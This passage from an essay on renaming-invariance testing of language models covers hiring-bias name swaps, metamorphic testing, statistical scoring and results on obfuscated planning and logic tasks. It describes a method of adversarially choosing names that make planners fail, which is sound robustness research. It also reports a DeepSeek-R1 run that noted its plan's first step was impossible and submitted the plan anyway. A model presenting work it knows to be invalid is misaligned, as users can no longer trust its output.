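These gaps understate how often the name changed the decision. GPT-3.5-turbo decided 1,396 pairs differently, 953 in favour of the White name and 443 in favour of the Black one. The gap reflects only the difference between those two counts, but the equation fails on all 1,396 pairs, a violation rate of 5.8 per cent. By that measure, even the models with no clear gap fail. Gemma-4-31B, the most consistent of the fourteen, still decided 547 pairs differently, or 2.3 per cent. The gap is relevant to discrimination between groups, but an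 applicant who loses an interview because of her name has a complaint whether or not such cases cancel out in the total.

The mathematics doesn't make any of these answers wrong. If the task were to predict which applicants employers will call back, a model that ignored names would lose some accuracy. Gao and colleagues modelled their study on a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which found that large American companies called back applicants with White names 1.6 percentage points more often. We treat applicants' names as interchangeable because we think employers should not act on them, and often because the law forbids it. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face claims that its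 algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

The law permits some such distinctions, even in hiring. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which American law permits or requires different treatment. For example, a synagogue that needs an executive director to plan its policies may restrict its search to Reform Jews. A test that treated "Reform Jews" and "Presbyterians" as interchangeable would count the legally correct answer as bias.

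A name swap also changes several things at once. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) put forty names on otherwise identical job applications, loan applications and emergency patients' records. They tested five current models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic difference after correction. These results are hard to compare directly with those of Gao and colleagues, because the prompts differed and there were only twelve basic profiles for each kind of decision. Two of Vohra and Ravikiran's cautions apply to both studies. Names suggest social class as well as race, so an audit can show that the name made a difference without showing which association was responsible. Models may also vary between runs even at the setting that should prevent it, so some of the 547 split pairs may be noise.

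### Fixing too few names, or too many

If C is too small, the test penalises knowledge that the task calls for. Another of Wang and colleagues' questions is about which item a clothing shop that bans headwear might refuse to let a job candidate wear: a baseball cap, a hijab, or neither. Employers in the United States must make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, so the answer is the cap. Swapping "baseball cap" and "hijab" changes only the order of the options, so the swap is an automorphism. By the lemma about the four-arrow graph, a renaming-invariant system that ignores the order of the options cannot pick the cap over the hijab, so it can only answer "neither", which is wrong.

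Many fairness tests contain this mistake. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed a fair model treats all groups alike. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule, even when they can recognise a relevant difference. They had ten models first decide whether the situation warranted different treatment and only then answer the question. This method scored best of the five they compared in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The score is the share of questions calling for different treatment that the model gets right, so a model could raise it by distinguishing between groups more often. Wang and colleagues therefore pair it with a second score, which falls when a model distinguishes between groups it should treat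 alike.

Some of these questions have no agreed answer. One asks whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black Americans among college teachers, and the benchmark counts yes as correct. Wang and colleagues accept that people with other values may want other answers, and let users choose which parts of the benchmark to apply. On such questions, people who disagree about C disagree about what is fair, and refining the test will not settle that.

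If C, the set of names held fixed, is too large, the test will miss shortcuts. Every system would pass if a tester fixed every name, but less extreme mistakes are easier to make. Suppose a tester keeps "Socrates" fixed in a logic puzzle because he was a real person. A model that answers "mortal" whenever it sees his name will pass, although the puzzle requires no knowledge of Socrates beyond its premises. Similarly, if a tester fixed applicants' names because they have real associations, a model would pass the hiring audit however prejudiced it was.

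Testers can more easily notice that C is too small than that it is too large. If C is too small, the test marks correct answers as failures, and a tester who reads through the failed items will find them. Answers reached by shortcuts pass when C is too large, and testers have less reason to reread passes.

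## How is a renaming test run and scored?

To test the equation, a tester first chooses the interchangeable names, then draws a renaming at random and applies it to every one of those names in the text. The tester gives the model the original and the renamed version in separate conversations, undoes the renaming in the answer to the renamed version, and compares the result with the answer to the original.

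In the road problem, only Corley has no road leading out. The renaming changes Arden to Bray, Bray to Corley, Corley to Dunmore and Dunmore to Arden. If the model answers "Corley" to the original problem and "Dunmore" to the renamed one, reversing the renaming turns "Dunmore" back into "Corley", so the answers match. If it answers "Corley" both times, the second answer turns back into "Bray", and the pair counts as a violation. Repeating this over many problems and renamings gives the violation rate.

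Small mistakes in the renaming can spoil the test. If a script replaces every Arden with Bray and then every Bray with Corley, two towns end up with the same name, so the script has to make all the replacements at once. It also has to leave alone ordinary words that are spelled like names, such as "reading" when one of the towns is Reading. The renaming needs to cover names outside the original problem too, because a model may produce them. If the model answers "Arden" to the renamed version, it has named a town that is no longer on the map, and undoing the renaming gives Dunmore, which doesn't match Corley.

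### Testing without an answer key

The tester never needed to know that Corley is the right answer. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that a software test normally needs an "oracle", something that determines whether an output is right. For language models, the oracle is usually a set of hand-labelled answers, which is expensive to produce. Metamorphic testing instead uses a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs. For renaming, if the second input is the first with ρ applied, the second output must be the first output with ρ applied. One relation works for any number of inputs, as *LLMORPH* (2026) points out, so a program can generate thousands of test cases. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the method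 with language models.

Without an answer key, the tester can't catch a model that is wrong in the same way on both versions of a problem. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with logic problems, models made such errors in 10 to 29 per cent of test pairs, depending on the model and the prompt.

A test can also raise false alarms, which are violations that don't reflect a real fault. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 937 violations, of which only about 60 per cent were real faults. Most of the others arose because it is hard to change ordinary language without changing its meaning. Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by changing a logical formula first and then translating it into English. They found five false alarms in a sample of 360 violations, but the sample may contain more, because people checked only the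 54 cases that a language model had flagged.

### Scoring many renamings of one problem

A model may handle one renaming of a problem and fail on the next. Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, therefore proposed a score for a whole set of renamings, which they call alpha-covariance. ("Alpha-equivalent" is the logician's term for expressions that differ only in the names of their variables.) Let P be the set of renamed inputs, and let U be the set of distinct outputs after undoing each renaming. The score is

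1 − (|U| − 1)/(|P| − 1),

where the bars mean "the number of members of". It is 1 if all the outputs agree and 0 if every output is different.

Suppose a tester runs five versions of the road problem and, after undoing the renamings, gets Corley four times and Arden once. With five inputs and two distinct outputs, the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Three Corleys and two Ardens would also score 0.75, because the formula counts distinct answers, not how often each occurs. The violation rate over pairs does differ, because 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree in the first case and 6 in the second.

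The score also depends on how many answers are possible. With three towns to choose from, a model that picks one at random produces at most three distinct answers, so over 101 renamings it scores at least 0.98. Alpha-covariance is more informative when answers are long and varied, but then even an accurate model can score very low. Işık and Li asked GPT-5.2 for truth values that make a logical formula true. Its answers were correct 99.73 per cent of the time, yet its alpha-covariance on formulas with five variables was 1.03 per cent. Five variables can be permuted in 120 ways, so the model gave roughly 119 different answers per formula.

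These results are compatible because a formula such as "p or q" has several solutions, and GPT-5.2 could give a different correct one each time. The score is also defined on token sequences, so "p true, q false" and "q false, p true" count as different answers unless the tester sorts the assignments first. A tester who cares only about harmful violations should use problems with one right answer, or run a program that checks each answer separately.

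### When the model samples its answers

Ties between equally good answers cause trouble even for a model that treats all names alike. Suppose the question is "Name one town with a road to Corley." Arden and Bray are both right, and an automorphism exchanges them. A model that picks each with probability one half treats the two towns identically, but it will disagree with itself on half of all repeats. For a policy that samples its answers, the equation therefore has to compare probabilities:

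π(ρy | ρx) = π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to input x. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) studies this property for rotations and other transformations as well as permutations.

No real model will satisfy the equation exactly, so a tester needs a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Højer suggests total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability, ignoring their signs. He would call a model approximately invariant if this distance never exceeds some small number ε. (His formula compares outputs as they stand, which suits answers like "yes". If the answers contain names, the tester has to undo the renaming first.)

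Suppose a model answers the original road problem with Corley 90 per cent of the time and Arden 10 per cent. On a renamed version, after its answers are translated back to the original names, it gives Corley 60 per cent of the time and Arden 40 per cent. The distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

Comparing only the most likely answers would miss this change, since Corley is ahead in both versions. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found an effect of this kind. They gave Qwen3-32B short biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gender in each, and asked for the person's profession. The swap changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless rewording did, but making a biography female reliably lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40 per cent.

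### How much disagreement is ordinary?

A perfectly invariant policy can have a high violation rate. If a model outputs Corley 90 per cent of the time and Arden 10 per cent on both versions of the road problem, two independent answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. The tester can measure this rate by running pairs of identical prompts and counting how often the answers differ.

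Both versions need rerunning, because a model may be less settled on one than on the other. In the example where Corley's share falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the original disagrees with its own rerun 18 per cent of the time and the renamed version with its own rerun 48 per cent of the time. The average is 33 per cent. An original answer differs from a renamed one with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, which leaves 9 percentage points to explain. In general, if the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂, … on the original and q₁, q₂, … on the renamed version, the excess is

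½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

This is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, as the equation requires. A baseline that uses only one of the two rerun rates doesn't have this property. In the example, it would give an excess of either 24 points or minus 6.

Here is how the correction might look in a full test. The numbers are invented, for 500 problems.

| Answers compared | Pairs that differ | Rate |
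|---|---|---|
| Original and renamed | 90 | 18% |
| Original, run twice | 55 | 11% |
| Renamed, run twice | 65 | 13% |
| Original and reworded, with the same names | 80 | 16% |

Subtracting the average rerun rate of 12 per cent from the headline figure of 18 per cent leaves 6 percentage points. The last row also gives reason to doubt that the names had much effect.

Many testers try to avoid the rerun problem by setting the model's temperature to zero, so it always picks the most probable next token. Zhou and colleagues did this for every model that allowed it. But answers can still vary at that setting, as Vohra and Ravikiran warned. The setting also exaggerates small shifts between nearly tied answers. If one answer has a 51% probability and another has 49%, a new name that moves two points from the first to the second will switch the model's answer completely. Reruns take little compute,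 so I see little reason to skip them.

### Did the names make the difference?

Any edit to a prompt may change a model's answer. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 per cent of them. When they reworded one sentence instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

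In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested edits to patients' gender and writing style on two Llama models, in 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The effect exceeded ordinary sampling variation in 14 combinations, but in 12 of those it was no larger than the effect of a comparable rewording. Reruns alone would not have shown that rewording could explain those 12 effects.

Yang and colleagues match each rewording to the edit under test by the share of tokens changed, because bigger edits change more answers. On one question, the smaller Llama model's rate of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 per cent as rewordings went from changing 5 per cent of the tokens to changing 60 per cent. Yang and colleagues also checked that the method can detect a real effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the smaller model changed its answer 87 per cent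 of the time, far above the baseline. However, a rewording may accidentally alter the meaning, which would raise the baseline and hide real effects.

A model that makes as many errors with new wording as with new names still violates the renaming equation if its errors exceed the rerun rate. This control shows only that the tester can't attribute those errors to the names in particular.

Replacement names should also have the same number of tokens as the originals. A familiar town name may be a single token, while a random string such as "qzvrkt" may be several, so an obfuscated task can be longer than the original and harder to copy accurately. The tester can also run the test twice, once with familiar but unrelated names and once with strings the model has probably never seen. If only the strings cause errors, the model may just have trouble handling odd strings. If familiar replacements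 cause just as many errors, odd strings can't be the explanation, and it becomes more likely that the model depends on the original names.

An average can also hide very different patterns of failure. Suppose a tester tries 20 renamings of each problem and finds an average violation rate of 5 per cent. Every problem might fail under one renaming, or 5 per cent of the problems might fail under all 20. The share of problems with at least one failure would be 100 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. This worst-case figure matters if someone might choose names to cause a failure, but it tends to rise with the number of renamings tried. A fair baseline is the same figure measured over 20 reruns of the identical prompt.

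### Tests of significance

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3, is the best-known early attempt to make renaming tests statistical. It used the "Linda problem" from psychology, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This judgment can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The models saw a worked example of the problem before answering a new one of the same type. Changing "Linda" to "Bob" in the worked example lowered the accuracy of every model tested.

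To judge such results, Jiang and colleagues used McNemar's test, a standard method for matched pairs. Let a be the number of pairs in which the model gets only the original right, and b the number in which it gets only the changed version right. If the change makes no difference to accuracy, a and b should be about equal, and the test statistic is

z = (b − a)/√(a + b).

With a = 60 and b = 30, z is about −3.2, and a value that far from zero would occur by chance in about two of every thousand tests. Ordinary variation between runs raises a and b equally, so it doesn't cause false alarms. With a = 45 and b = 45, z is zero, although the change affected just as many pairs. McNemar's test detects a shift in one direction, so it can miss a model that violates the renaming equation on many problems. It also needs an answer key and treats two different wrong answers as the same result.

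Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test for any kind of difference between a model's answers to two versions of a prompt. They sample answers to each version, pool them, and repeatedly split the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes. If changing the prompt had no effect, the difference between the original groups should be typical of the differences between the random ones. If m of B random splits show a difference at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + m)/(1 + B). A small p-value is evidence that the change had an effect.

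Suppose a model answers Corley in 18 of 20 runs of the original road problem and in 12 of 20 runs of the renamed one. Splitting the 40 answers at random into two groups of 20 would produce a gap at least this large about 6.5 per cent of the time, so this fall from 90 to 60 per cent isn't significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With twice as many runs and the same percentages, that 6.5 per cent drops below 1 per cent. A handful of runs is rarely enough to reach a conclusion about a single problem, though a tester can combine evidence from many problems.

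Rauba and colleagues compare answers by similarity of meaning, which they compute from numerical representations of the text. For a renaming test I would use exact matches instead, since two town names may count as similar even when only one is correct.

Kernel tests are another way to compare the samples. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are. The squared "maximum mean discrepancy" is the average similarity within one sample, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them. If the kernel gives 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the squared discrepancy is twice the excess disagreement defined above, so it is 0.18 in the example with an excess of 9 points.

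*Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) uses this measure to test whether a single distribution stays the same under a set of transformations, by comparing a sample with a randomly transformed copy. Chiu and colleagues extend the idea to the relation between inputs and outputs. For the road problem, their method would start with a log of the model's answers to differently named versions. The tester puts every case into a standard form, with towns A, B and C, and then randomly reassigns the original sets of names to the cases. This shuffling makes no systematic difference if the policy is invariant. But if the policy works properly only when Arden is on the map, all the wrong answers in the real log go with maps without Arden, and shuffling breaks that link. Chiu and colleagues applied their tests to particle physics and a classifier of handwritten digits.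 With language models, testers can usually use the simpler method of asking again with new names, but the log-based approach would be useful to an auditor who has records of a system and can't query it.

### Why testing cannot prove invariance

A single violation by a deterministic program proves that it isn't renaming-invariant, but no general method can prove that a program is. *Expressiveness and Complexity* includes an exercise to prove that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program that maps databases to relations is generic.

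No algorithm can always tell whether a program is generic. One proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. No algorithm can solve it. Given any program M, we can build a second program that reads a road map and runs M for as many steps as the map has towns. The second program returns all the towns if M is still running at that point, and only the alphabetically first town if M has stopped. If M never stops, the second program is generic. If M stops after a million steps, the second program respects every renaming on maps with fewer than a million towns, but chooses by the alphabet on maps with a million or more. An algorithm that could always recognise a generic program would therefore solve the halting problem.

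Violations are easier to establish. If a program always returns an answer and isn't generic, a systematic search through databases and renamings will eventually find a pair that breaks the equation. But a search that hasn't yet found a violation can't show whether one exists.

The theorem covers arbitrary programs, but some particular programs can be proved generic. A domain Turing machine is generic because of the operations it has, and Işık and Li prove the same for a neural network they designed for the purpose. A language model also accepts texts only up to a maximum length, so in principle a tester could check every input. For the four-arrow graph with single letters as names, the tester would have a manageable 7,800 databases to check. But with 10,000 possible town names, there are about a trillion ways to name the three towns in a single road problem.

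Sampling can still bound the violation rate. If a tester draws 3,000 pairs independently and finds no violations, the rate for problems and names drawn in the same way is below about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the test can easily miss a rare dependence on names. A policy that fails only when one particular name out of the 10,000 appears has about a 40 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 trials if each renamed problem uses three names.

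## How do planning models fare when the names are scrambled?

Classical planning suits renaming tests because a file contains every rule of the puzzle and a program can check any answer. The tests are hard to run in ordinary language, where people leave premises unstated and someone may have to judge each answer by hand. Researchers have been scrambling the names in planning puzzles since 2022, long enough to compare several generations of models.

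### Three blocks and four actions

A classical planning task has an initial state, a goal and a set of possible actions. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Researchers usually write these tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One PDDL file defines a domain's actions and its predicates, which are the properties and relations that can hold there. A second file defines the objects, initial state and goal of a single task in that domain.

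In the standard example, Blocksworld, a robot hand stacks blocks on a table. Suppose block c is on block a, while a and b stand on the table. The task file gives the initial state as

(on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b) (clear b) (clear c) (handempty)

and the goal as (on a b). "Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block. For each action, the domain file lists preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, the hand can pick up a block x if (clear x), (ontable x) and (handempty) all hold. Afterwards (holding x) is true and those three facts are false. The other three actions are "unstack", which lifts a block off another block, "put-down", which places the held block on the table, and "stack", which places it on another block.

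The hand can't pick up a straight away, because c is on it. This plan works:

unstack c a → put-down c → pick-up a → stack a b

We can now replace "pick-up" with "wug" and "clear" with "dax" in both files, and rename everything else the same way. To check a plan, a program keeps a list of the facts that currently hold and looks up each precondition in that list. Renaming changes the precondition and the list together, so every lookup gives the same result. After each action, the renamed task's list matches the original task's list with the names changed, so the renamed plan reaches the renamed goal. The same argument works in reverse, so the two tasks have the same valid plans apart from the names. In database terms, the function that returns all the valid plans for a task is a generic query, with only PDDL's own keywords, such as "precondition", in the set C of fixed names.

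Predicates are hard to swap in ordinary language because of unstated rules, but a PDDL file states all its rules. If the file left out (clear x) as a precondition for picking up a block, the checker would accept a plan that takes the bottom block out of a tower.

Most tasks have many valid plans, so testers run each of a model's two plans through a checker, usually a program named VAL, and compare success rates rather than the plans themselves. The scores below therefore show how much the success rate falls, which can be much less than the violation rate if some tasks go from failure to success.

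### Mystery Blocksworld

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University developed PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models, in 2022. Its obfuscated tasks replace the usual names with random strings or unrelated words. The best known are the Mystery Blocksworld tasks, in which picking up a block becomes "attack", and a block on another block "craves" it.

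Two years later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) described progress on PlanBench as "surprisingly slow". The best conventional language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, according to the news site The Decoder, while conventional models failed almost completely on the mystery version, in which the blocks become objects that crave each other. OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, did much better on both, but its score still fell from 97.8 per cent on the ordinary tasks to 52.8 per cent on the mystery ones.

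PlanBench is now a weak test for strong models. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and can all be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The tasks have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them, including the mystery versions.

### Eight domains, 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) avoided both weaknesses in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since extended to models from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Besides Blocksworld, the domains are:

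- Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle
- Miconic, in which an elevator carries passengers
- Rovers, about exploring a planet
- Transport, about delivering packages
- Floortile, in which robots paint a pattern on a floor
- Childsnack, about making sandwiches for children with allergies
- Spanner, about collecting spanners to tighten nuts

The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

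Each model received the two PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, and VAL checked the result. For the obfuscated version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, predicate and object with a random string. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each model solved.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Share of score kept |
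|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |

The best conventional planning program, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. Scrambling the names does not affect such programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu with the original names, but three fewer than Scorpion Maidu when random strings replaced them.

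With scrambled names, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer tasks in all eight domains, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks in Floortile but four more in Transport. Its total fell by 14, but its scores by domain imply that at least 22 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse.

With one attempt per task, we can't tell how many of these changes would also have occurred if the models had tried the same tasks again. McNemar's test helps a little, but its statistic depends on how many tasks had a different result, and the published scores only put limits on that number. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the statistic is between 1 and 3, so the fall of 14 tasks might be chance. For GPT-5 it is at least 3.9, so the fall of 53 tasks is very unlikely to be chance.

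The scores also don't measure how much reasoning a model used. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so the limit may have caused some of its failures. Even where it solved both versions of a task, the names may have affected how much reasoning it needed.

### Recognising a domain without its names

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning can be inspected, and Corrêa and colleagues found that the model often worked out which puzzle it had been given. An agent that moves around a grid pushing things onto marked squares is playing Sokoban, for example, whatever the squares are called. The model consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

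Renaming can't rule out that a model will recognise Blocksworld, because the pattern of preconditions and effects stays the same. Once a model recognises Blocksworld, it can use a method it knows from training, such as putting every block on the table and then building the towers from scratch. Gemini often solved Blocksworld tasks this way.

If Gemini's high score on obfuscated tasks came from recognising the puzzles, scrambling the names should have lowered its score more in the domains it didn't recognise. Its total fell by 5 per cent in those four domains (from 141 to 134) and by 7 per cent in the four it recognised (from 104 to 97). The comparison is rough, because there are only four domains on each side and they differ in other ways too, but it gives no sign that the model depended on recognising the puzzle.

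### Scrambling some of the names

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open-weight model from Alibaba, on 40 Blocksworld tasks. They replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and predicate names with meaningless ones.

| Names replaced | Tasks solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 52–80% |
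| 25% | 62.5% | 47–76% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 33–63% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24–53% |
| All | 40.0% | 26–55% |

The model solved 27 of the 40 tasks with the original names and 16 when all the names were scrambled. It never declined to answer. As more names were scrambled, it more often wrote actions that were malformed or not allowed in the current state.

The intervals are too wide to show whether scrambling each additional quarter of the names makes a difference, and even the first and last intervals overlap slightly. Comparing the two extremes task by task would be a more sensitive test, since every condition uses the same 40 tasks.

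Another result from the same study shows why the tasks have to be the same under both sets of names. When Debnath and colleagues generated separate sets of 40 tasks each for ordinary and Mystery Blocksworld, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30 per cent of the ordinary tasks and 35 per cent of the mystery ones. With so few tasks, differences in difficulty between the sets can easily hide the effect of the names, so the higher mystery score doesn't show that scrambling them helped.

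### Training on scrambled names

The models discussed so far were trained on ordinary text, and scrambled names appeared only in the test. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, also scrambled the names in training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 40,000 tasks with solutions from ten planning domains. With the original names, the trained model solved 82.9 per cent of new tasks from the same domains.

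They then trained another copy with labels such as a_0 for an action and p_3 for a predicate. They reassigned the labels for each task, so p_3 could mean "clear" in one task and "holding" in the next. The share of scrambled tasks rose gradually during training. This copy solved 71.4 per cent of the scrambled tasks it was tested on.

Results varied widely around the average. At the extremes, success fell from 98 per cent to zero in a domain named Maintenance and rose from 90 to 100 per cent in Blocksworld. Belcamino and colleagues can't say whether the model failed at Maintenance because the names had lost their meaning or because the same name no longer meant the same thing from one task to the next.

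Changing the format of the solutions lowered success about as much as changing the names. When Belcamino and colleagues kept the names but removed the step numbers and brackets from the plans, average success fell to 72.2 per cent, and success on Blocksworld fell from 90 to 4 per cent. This model was sensitive to other surface features of the task besides names.

Neither copy, nor the one with the new format, solved any of the 500 tasks from two domains absent from training. Their actions were mostly legal, but the plans looped or wandered without approaching the goal. The copy trained on scrambled names could therefore solve tasks without meaningful names in nine familiar domains, but it had no method that worked in a new one. These are single runs of a very small model, so they are weak evidence about what larger models learn.

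### Names selected to cause failure

Random names are a mild test if some names are much worse for a model than others. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) searched for the worse ones. They compared random English words with names generated by a small language model they had trained to make planning fail. A solver confirmed that each renamed task still had a solution.

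The experiments used Blocksworld and two easy tasks in a small grid world. In "Unlock", an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. In the other, it only has to reach a given object. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four reasoning models solved in one attempt without outside help.

| Model | Task | Original names | Random words | Selected names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unlock | 83 | 73 | 14 |
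| DeepSeek-R1 | Blocksworld | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| o4-mini | Unlock | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| o4-mini | Blocksworld | 92 | 44 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Unlock | 59 | 47 | 26 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Blocksworld | 91 | 28 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Unlock | 83 | 80 | 55 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Blocksworld | 93 | 21 | 12 |

Obadinma and Zhu report that selected names can cut success by over 70 per cent, but this describes the worst cases, such as o4-mini's fall from 93 to 16 on Unlock. On the task of reaching an object, gpt-oss-120b fell only from 98 to 81. In Blocksworld, random words were enough to cause most of the drop. On Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b still did well with random words, perhaps because the grid squares kept names such as c_0_0, which show how the room is laid out. Only the selected names caused a large fall for these two models on that task.

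The trained model produced strange compounds rather than names that are misleading in the usual sense, such as "pick-up" and "put-down" swapped around. One set of names that made DeepSeek-R1 fail in Blocksworld replaced "on" with "suddenlyfurnacesundermine". Obadinma and Zhu also asked the small model, before its training, to invent deceptive names, but these didn't hurt performance more reliably than random words did. In Blocksworld, o4-mini solved 72 per cent of tasks with the supposedly deceptive names and 44 per cent with random words.

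The length of the names doesn't explain the result either. The selected names were longer on average than the random words. But on the task of reaching an object, the sets of selected names that DeepSeek-R1 failed with averaged 11 characters per name, while the sets it succeeded with averaged 16.

A model could fail because it can't work out what the strange names stand for. To test this, Obadinma and Zhu asked models to propose a sensible word for each name, rewrote the task with those words and had the models plan again. On the task of reaching an object, o4-mini's success rose from 60 to 98 per cent. The model could evidently recover most of the meanings when asked, but had not used them well while planning. The evidence from Blocksworld is weaker. Only about half of the proposed words matched the originals in meaning, and success rose from 33 to 55 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and from 40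 to 64 per cent for o4-mini.

Sometimes the model seems to abandon the search for a valid plan. In one failed Blocksworld run, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the first action of its plan was impossible and that it might have misunderstood the objects, then submitted the plan anyway. When Obadinma and Zhu told it that a plan had failed and allowed up to three tries, its success rate in Blocksworld with selected names rose from 33 to 76 per cent. With the same help, o4-mini's success rate rose only from 40 to 44 per cent.

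### How the gap has moved

The gap between the number of tasks solved with original names and with scrambled names at first widened as models improved. In Corrêa and colleagues' results it was 20 tasks for GPT-4.1 and 53 for GPT-5, but zero for GPT-3.5, which solved no tasks even with the original names. The share of the original score that remains after scrambling is therefore more informative. It rose from zero for GPT-4.1 to 74 per cent for GPT-5, both released in 2025. On the smaller PlanBench tasks, o1 had kept 54 per cent in 2024, when conventional models kept almost nothing. The three Gemini models kept 88, 87 and 94 per cent, so their dependence on names was already small and most of the improvement within that family was in planning itself.

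A newer OpenAI model appears to break the trend. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025, since updated) tested models without tools on PlanBench. GPT-5.4 scored 49.3 per cent on a delivery domain with ordinary names, 7.3 per cent on an obfuscated one and 33.3 per cent on Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.8, 97.5 and 97.0 per cent on the same three sets.

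Two results cast doubt on the GPT-5.4 scores. A language model graded each plan by comparing it with a reference solution, and when it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers again, the scores on these sets moved by 6 to 10 points. Also, the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 per cent over the four PlanBench sets in the study, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 28. Something other than planning ability probably held GPT-5.4 back, so its scores are poor evidence that newer models depend more on names than older ones.

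Nearly all of this progress was measured with random strings or PlanBench's fixed vocabulary, names that nobody chose to defeat the model. A search for harmful names tests something closer to the worst case, where scores can fall much further. On Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 lost 10 points with random words and 69 with selected ones. The four models that Obadinma and Zhu tested all date from 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94 per cent of its score with random names, but that figure doesn't measure how it would do with names selected to harm its performance.

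## How do models fare with renamed problems in logic, mathematics and code?

Outside planning, published results on renaming differ widely, in large part because the experiments used different methods to rename problems and count failures. In the largest logic experiment, models changed about a third of their verdicts when the names changed. On competition mathematics, new names lowered average accuracy by about three percentage points.

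### Logic problems in English

Zhou and colleagues took problems from three benchmarks that state each problem both in English and in first-order logic. A program made one of twenty kinds of change to the formulas, and a language model translated the result back into English. Six models classified the conclusion as True, False or Unknown in both the original and changed versions.

Of the 3,091 pairs, 400 test renaming. Half of these replace a constant, an individual's name such as Tom, and half replace predicates. Another 1,000 pairs change the premises in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as reordering them, repeating one or adding an irrelevant one. The table shows how often each model's verdict changed.

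| Model | New constants | New predicates | Both kinds of renaming | Changed premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 25.0% | 27.75% | 14.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.5% | 35.2% | 31.8% | 10.6% |
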